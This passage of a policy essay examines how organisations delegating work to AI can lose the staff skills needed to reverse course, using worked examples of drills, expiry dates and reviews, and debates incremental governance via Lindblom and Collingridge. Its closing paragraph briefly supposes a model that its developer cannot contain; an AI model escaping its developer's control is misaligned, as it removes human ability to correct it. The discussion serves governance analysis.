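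It probably helps to restore a dropped subject before the gap in teaching grows long. The US Coast Guard Academy dropped celestial navigation in 2005 and restored it in 2008, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Most people who taught a subject are still working three years after it is dropped.

Airlines try to keep pilots from losing the skill of flying by hand. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France flight over the Atlantic disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when the workload was low. This costs little, because pilots practice on flights the airline already operates.

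It is less clear how much pilots practise. In 2016, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand. The kind of practice also matters. A pilot who holds the controls while the computer navigates practises only the manual skills, which fade more slowly. For a caseworker, the equivalent would be typing out a decision the AI has already reached. To get useful practice, the caseworker would need to decide the claim before seeing the AI's answer.

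Sweden has used law to keep cash available as an alternative to electronic payment. In the central bank's surveys, the share of Swedes who had paid for their latest purchase in cash fell from 39% in 2010 to 9% in 2020. Since 2021 the largest banks have had to provide cash services across the country, so that no more than 0.3% of the population lives over 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw money. The banks bear the cost and presumably pass some of it on to their customers.

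The law kept cash available but didn't bring back its use or require shops to accept it. Cash is only a partial fallback if people can withdraw it but not spend it. An AI policy could leave a similar gap. A ministry might require its offices to employ people who can decide claims, while the software accepts only decisions in the AI system's format. The cash law does set a measurable minimum that applies in good years as well as bad, which the benefits office lacked.

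Fallback capacity usually fails because training and testing become a formality. Staff attend a short course, practise on easy cases or let the same few experts take every test. The manager can check for this by giving randomly chosen staff ordinary cases to handle without AI and comparing their speed and errors with the previous year's. If the people who pass are older each time, that is a bad sign, because newer staff never learned the skill.

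### Limits and expiry dates

If staff can still do the work themselves, an office can stop delegating it to the AI, but managers may never choose to. A limit set in advance, such as a minimum number of caseworkers, works best if only people who have passed a test without AI help in the past year count toward it. Otherwise the office could meet the minimum with staff who have only approved the AI's proposals.

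If a permission to delegate has an expiry date, it ends unless someone makes the case for renewing it, instead of continuing until someone objects. This is useful for the later steps in a series, which get less attention than the first. The Office of Management and Budget takes a small step in this direction by telling agencies to decide, where practicable, on criteria for ending the use of an AI system. It mentions changes in cost, in the agency's needs and in the model's performance. It does not mention a decline in the agency's own ability to do the work, and the agency that sets the criteria also applies them.

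An expiry date on a permission is useful only if it comes before the fallback is gone. If, in year five, the benefits office had received a two-year permission to automate simple claims, it would have had to apply again in year seven. A five-year permission would have expired in year ten, by which time the office could not have managed without the system and would have had to renew.

Renewing permissions can also become automatic. One remedy is to require specific evidence, such as a test the office has passed without AI in the past twelve months, and let the permission lapse if there is none. The ministry could also hold back part of the office's AI budget until the office passes. If these safeguards were failing, the records would show that permissions were nearly always renewed on the same terms, usually just before they expired, and that managers raised their limits soon after reaching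 them.

### Reviewing the accumulated total

Suppose an agency with 60 officers checks the papers for imported food at a large port, where about 1,000 consignments arrive each working day. AI translates the documents, compares them with earlier shipments and clears everything that looks low-risk. The agency wants to let the AI clear medium-risk consignments too. The proposal looks safe when reviewed alone, because the agency could reverse it within a week.

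A review of the total asks what would happen if all the AI stopped at once. An officer working unaided can clear 25 consignments a day, and the port has room for 4,000 to wait. If *n* officers can do the work unaided, the port fills up after

4,000 / (1,000 − 25*n*) working days,

as long as *n* is below 40. With 40 or more, the agency could carry on indefinitely.

The agency's last test of its exit plan found that bringing in another supplier would take 30 working days. It therefore set a rule in advance to approve no further delegation if it could keep working for less than 30 days without AI. Under the formula, it needs at least 35 capable officers, who could keep working for 32 days. Personnel files list 36 as qualified. But the last drill was 26 months ago, and the agency requires one at least every 12 months, so the reviewer orders a new one. The agency switches off the AI for two days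 without warning the officers, and eight of the 36 make too many mistakes or can't finish.

| | According to the files | According to the drill | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers able to work unaided | 36 of 60 (60%) | 28 of 60 (47%) | At least 35 (58%) |
| Consignments cleared per day without AI | 900 | 700 | At least 875 |
| Time until the port is full | 40 working days | 13 working days | At least 30 |
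| Time since the last drill | 26 months | None | At most 12 months |

The drill found 22% fewer capable officers than the files listed, but that shortfall cut the time the agency could last by two thirds. With 36 officers, the backlog grows by only 100 consignments a day, and losing eight of them triples that growth. An agency that can almost keep up can therefore lose most of its safety margin when a few people leave. Growth in trade would have a similar effect even if nobody left.

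The rule now stops the new proposal. If the AI also took over medium-risk consignments and this left four more officers out of practice, the agency would last only ten days. The agency doesn't have to take back anything it has already delegated, but it needs seven more officers who can pass the drill, and the eight who failed are the obvious people to retrain. If 35 officers then spent two days a month working unaided, this would take up about 6% of the agency's staff time. The actual loss of working time would be smaller, since they would still be clearing consignments on those days.

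The agency should start recruiting before it reaches the limit of 35 capable officers. If a new officer takes a year to train and four capable ones leave each year, it should start when it has 39, so that it still has 35 when the recruits are ready. Its own files listed only 36, so by that rule it should already have been recruiting.

Switching off the AI for a drill delays food at the port, and in a benefits office it would delay payments to people who need them. A less disruptive drill hides the AI's answers for a random tenth of the cases. This tests whether officers can still do the work without the AI, but not whether they could handle every case at once, so the agency would still need an occasional full drill at a quieter time of year.

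Like the other safeguards, a review can become a formality. DORA requires the management of a financial firm to review its policy on critical technology suppliers at least once a year, but a board can do this without finding out whether the policy works. Managers may announce drills in advance, hold them on the quietest day of the year, or leave systems off the list of what the agency has delegated. A reviewer should be suspicious if the pass rate jumps whenever staff know the date of a drill, or if an outage reveals AI in a process that the review never mentioned. The agency should choose a reviewer who does not answer to the managers making the proposals, and give that person the authority to stop a proposal. If a review has never stopped anything, the agency may be in good shape, but it is also possible that the limits are too loose or that nobody dares to apply them.

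## Does cumulative lock-in refute incremental AI governance?

The agency that inspects food at the port delegates to AI in small steps and learns from each one, as Lindblom recommended. But it also rejects a step that looks safe on its own because that step would make the others harder to undo. A critic of incrementalism could take this as an admission that small steps and honest reviews are not enough. A defender would answer that the agency still works in small steps and has only learned to review them better.

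### The case against small steps

Lindblom defends small steps on the grounds that people can correct their mistakes. The critic replies that some mistakes, such as the benefits office's dependence on its supplier, come to light only when they have become too difficult to correct. The critic adds that more careful reviews would not have helped, because testing one step at a time cannot detect the problem.

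In the invented city with ten functions, the newest function would cost the same to take back whether the cost of recovering the older ones stayed fixed or grew every year. A reviewer who looked only at each new step would therefore see the same figures in both cases, even though the city could afford to take back all ten functions only if those costs stayed fixed.

A good record of corrections can even mislead people. By year five, the manager of the benefits office might have fixed a dozen faults within weeks of noticing them. That is sound evidence that the office can undo recent steps, but the manager could easily mistake it for evidence that the office can also undo old ones.

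This argument refutes the rule that any reversible step is safe, but not everything Lindblom proposed. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also wanted people likely to be affected by a policy to take part in making it, since their constant adjustments to one another help prevent the worst mistakes. In the benefits office, the caseworkers' union or a claimants' charity might have objected to the cancelled trainee intake long before a problem appeared in any figures. This protection fails when the people affected have no say, or when they don't yet know that the decision concerns them, like someone who will first claim a benefit in ten years.

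### Collingridge's reply

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described much the same problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". Writers on technology now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

Genus and Stirling show that Collingridge, who drew heavily on Lindblom, favored small steps despite the dilemma. He thought that people would always misjudge technologies, so they should prefer those whose faults they can find quickly and fix cheaply. He also advised against any decision that people cannot take incrementally.

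Collingridge judged how flexible a technology is by qualities that people can observe today, instead of trying to predict its effects. He asked how long it takes to discover and remedy a mistake, what the remedy costs, and how much worse off the mistake leaves people than the right choice would have. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, among other cases.

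An AI subscription has almost none of these warning signs for the customer. The benefits office could start using its drafting tool within days, pay by the month and cancel at any time. The slow and expensive part of going back was training people, which a checklist about the machine would not cover. Collingridge's more general question, how long it takes to remedy a mistake, does cover it if the office counts the time needed to rebuild its staff.

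A reversibility test therefore belongs to the incrementalist tradition, since Collingridge, a follower of Lindblom, proposed something very like it more than forty years ago. The critic has refuted a simple version of incrementalism that many organisations still use, but not the version Collingridge defended.

There is also evidence that people can sometimes escape the dilemma. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control has often worked when a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they began to clean them up, but regulation caught up because people understood exhaust fumes and could measure them. Parson adds that late regulation counts as success only if nature does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in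 the meantime.

Parson lists AI among the hard cases because the name covers so many capabilities and uses that rules for "AI" can easily miss what they were meant to regulate. But some of the ways AI could cause lock-in are familiar. For example, whatever AI turns out to do, a personnel department knows roughly when its staff will retire and how long it took to train the last group of recruits. The comparison with cars is less encouraging about timing, because cutting emissions clears smog but using less AI does not bring back caseworkers who have retired.

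### Does the test need foresight after all?

The hardest objection to answer is about which abilities to protect. No ministry can keep people in practice at everything they used to do, so it seems to need to know which abilities it will one day want back, and incrementalists say that people lack this kind of foresight. If the ministry does have it, it could have planned the whole policy in advance, and if it doesn't, the test protects the wrong abilities.

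The choice requires less foresight than this suggests. Suppose a ministry has delegated four functions to AI and has 8 a year to spend on fallback capacity. The invented figures below give the harm from each week without a function, and the time the ministry would need to restore that function if the AI became unavailable and there were no fallback.

| Function | Harm per week | Weeks to restore | Total harm | Yearly cost of a fallback |
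|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding benefit claims | 5 | 100 | 500 | 8 |
| Detecting fraud | 1 | 60 | 60 | 4 |
| Answering the telephone | 2 | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| Translating leaflets | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The ministry can protect either its ability to decide claims or the other three functions together. Losing the first would do 500 units of harm, and losing the other three would do 81. The ministry should therefore protect claims unless it thinks each of the other systems is more than six times as likely to fail. It can make this choice without knowing how likely any failure is, or whether the cause would be a price rise, a lawsuit or a cyberattack.

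Some foresight is still necessary because the harm figures describe what people need today, and needs change, as the US Navy found with navigation by the stars. A ministry could also leave a function off its list because nobody has thought of it as a separate skill. General resources, such as adaptable staff and good written records, give some protection against such surprises, but they cannot replace trained specialists.

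Time to reverse has its own weakness, which is that it is a forecast rather than a measurement. When an office says it could rebuild its staff in two years, the estimate is good while the office still takes on trainees every year and can see how long they need. Once it has skipped several intakes, it has no recent evidence, and its estimate may stay at two years while the real figure doubles. The office therefore has to start measuring before it has any reason to worry, and treat an estimate it can no longer check as a warning.

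The test can also fail when many organisations apply it separately. Suppose ten benefits offices each plan to recruit thirty former caseworkers if their AI fails, and only sixty such people in the region are willing to return. Each office can truthfully say it could find enough recruits, but together they would need 300. If all ten use the same supplier, they may well need them in the same month. The offices have repeated the original mistake on a larger scale, because each has tested its own reversal without counting the others'. Somebody has to add up the plans, which is much easier for a ministry that oversees all ten offices than for competing firms or rival governments.

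### Would a bigger plan do better?

A government that tried to avoid lock-in by deciding at the outset how far AI should go, and designing everything around that decision, would be making its plan when it knew least, and people would then build a great deal on top of it. In Collingridge's studies of large projects, large units could be cheap to run once they were in place, but slow and expensive to change if they turned out to be a mistake.

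Errors in large plans can also be hard to see. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers then get used to plentiful energy and use more of it, which makes the forecast look correct. A government that bought computing capacity for all the AI its offices might want could wrongly conclude that its forecast was right, because the offices would find uses for the extra capacity.

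Genus and Stirling concede that incrementalism has trouble with problems such as climate change, which seem to demand large changes quickly. They argue that small steps may add up to a transformation, but the tension remains. However, if small steps can add up to a result nobody wanted, people can also use them to reach one they intend.

*Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore, Bernstein and Auld, 2012), an article about climate policy, recommends modest policies that are difficult to reverse from the start and gain supporters over time. It does so because governments tend to put off costly action even when they know that time is running out. A subsidy for home insulation could work like this, because builders who install insulation and families who expect the subsidy would resist its repeal. On this view, lock-in can be a tool of governance, and more reversibility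 is not always better.

For AI, this suggests treating delegations and safeguards differently. A ministry should be able to withdraw an AI system easily, but it should be harder for a manager short of money to cancel trainee intakes. Levin and colleagues' approach would give the intakes their own defenders, perhaps colleges that teach the course and a union that negotiates the number of places.

A safeguard can also be mistaken, and its defenders will then protect a mistake. Parson argues that controls adopted under deep uncertainty must leave room to tighten, loosen or redirect them later. A law can follow both recommendations if it fixes the duty but leaves the amount open. For instance, it could require every benefits office to test how well its staff work without AI each year and publish the results, while the ministry revises the required number of caseworkers as it learns more. An office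 could still waste money testing a skill that has become useless, but that would cost much less than rebuilding a whole staff.

### Britain's small steps and Europe's single law

Gikay (2024), in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism*, compares the European Union's AI Act, a single law for all industries, with Britain's incremental plan as it stood in mid-2024. Britain intended to have existing regulators each apply five common principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own fields. Gikay prefers the British approach because regulators can adjust their rules as evidence of harm comes in.

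The main complaint about the AI Act is that it relies on closed lists of high-risk uses. A delivery robot can count as high-risk even if it never leaves a warehouse, because of the product law that covers it, and which law applies may depend on the robot's seats, wheels and speed. Software that forecasts migration across whole regions is not on the list, although governments could use it to keep migrants out. The European Commission can add uses, but only under eight existing headings, and Parliament and the member states then have three to six months to object. Gikay expects politicians to be reluctant to reopen a law they have celebrated as a major success.

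This illustrates how a large plan can lock in errors, though the Commission's quick move to amend the Data Act suggests that European laws are not always so rigid. Gikay also criticizes the British plan, which at first put regulators under no legal duty to apply the principles. Incrementalism requires correction as well as flexibility, and a regulator with no duty to act could let a problem grow.

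The comparison covers how easily governments can change their rules, but not how easily people can stop using AI. A regulator might rewrite its guidance in a week, but that would not give a benefits office its caseworkers back. Flexible rules help prevent lock-in only if regulators change them while offices can still comply.

Waiting for evidence of harm can make regulators miss that moment. Gikay defends the approach with the example of British police, who use facial recognition cameras in public places. A review of six trials in London between 2016 and 2019 found that the system was right only about 19% of the time. Yet in seven years of use to the end of 2023, the police had not wrongly arrested anyone because of a false match. Gikay credits safeguards, including officers who check each alert before acting on it.

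The record is a good argument against banning the cameras merely because they are inaccurate. But it is evidence about cameras and attentive officers together. If a police force spent less time on checking because of the good record, that record would no longer be much evidence of the risk. A regulator that waits for a wrongful arrest would learn about the decline in checking only after the skilled officers had gone. It could follow the evidence and still act in time if it counted that decline as evidence too.

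### Six weeks' delay and two or three days gained

Even a good test comes too late if circumstances change faster than people can respond. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had put this into practice by delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, for at least six weeks.

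Anthropic wanted the delay mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). No security incident had prompted the decision, and the company said it would wait longer if necessary. This is a good example of incrementalism, since the developer noticed that its precautions were falling behind and took a small corrective step before anything went wrong.

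The step may have been too small to change the overall pace much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The company has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that even long waits of this kind have a limited effect because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

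The table compares these measures with a stronger one proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a limit on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project, but they concern different milestones, so the comparison is rough.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
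| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | A rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI's abilities |

These figures come from a model and are very uncertain. They also leave out what Anthropic gained from the six weeks. If the company used that time to make its next AI model much harder to steal, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But a company that hopes to give society more time to respond would need to take a far larger step, or one that its rivals take too.

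Competition limits how often a company can take such steps alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Two such delays would use up almost all of a three-month lead. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the world still lacks the technical and political tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Until such tools exist, developers can change their own decisions but have little control over the field's overall pace.

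Speed matters for the benefits office in a different way. Suppose going back becomes unaffordable four years after the office automates simple claims. A yearly review may take up to a year to reveal a problem, and the ministry may need another year to approve the money, which leaves two years to spare. If a round of dismissals cut the four years to eighteen months, the approval could come six months too late.

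However, faster AI does not automatically shorten the time available, because people don't retire sooner when a new model comes out. An office that delegated everything within a year but kept its staff would still have nearly all of its caseworkers at the end of that year. Quick delegation is most dangerous when employers dismiss people just as quickly or take on more work than people could ever handle.

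### When each side is right

The critic is right about any organisation that approves steps one at a time and never asks what it would take to undo them all. The critic is also right where the warning comes only after the steps can no longer be undone, however good the review, or where nobody has the authority to assess the combined effect of separate organisations' decisions. Competing AI developers are close to this last case, as are ten offices that all rely on the same sixty former caseworkers.

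The defender of incremental governance is right where an organisation can say which functions it must not lose, test whether people can still perform them, and act on a bad result in time. A benefits office can do all three unless its ministry refuses to pay for them. A comprehensive plan would need much the same information and would commit the office before anyone had seen the AI at work. Small steps, with a test of their combined effect, are the better choice for the office because it can stop at any point and keep what it has learned.

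Neither position helps much with a single step that could do irreparable damage, such as training a model that its developer cannot contain. Nobody can correct that error afterwards, and reviewing accumulated steps would add nothing to a warning about this one. Collingridge advised avoiding decisions that people cannot take incrementally, but if only one developer follows that advice, a rival may take the step instead.
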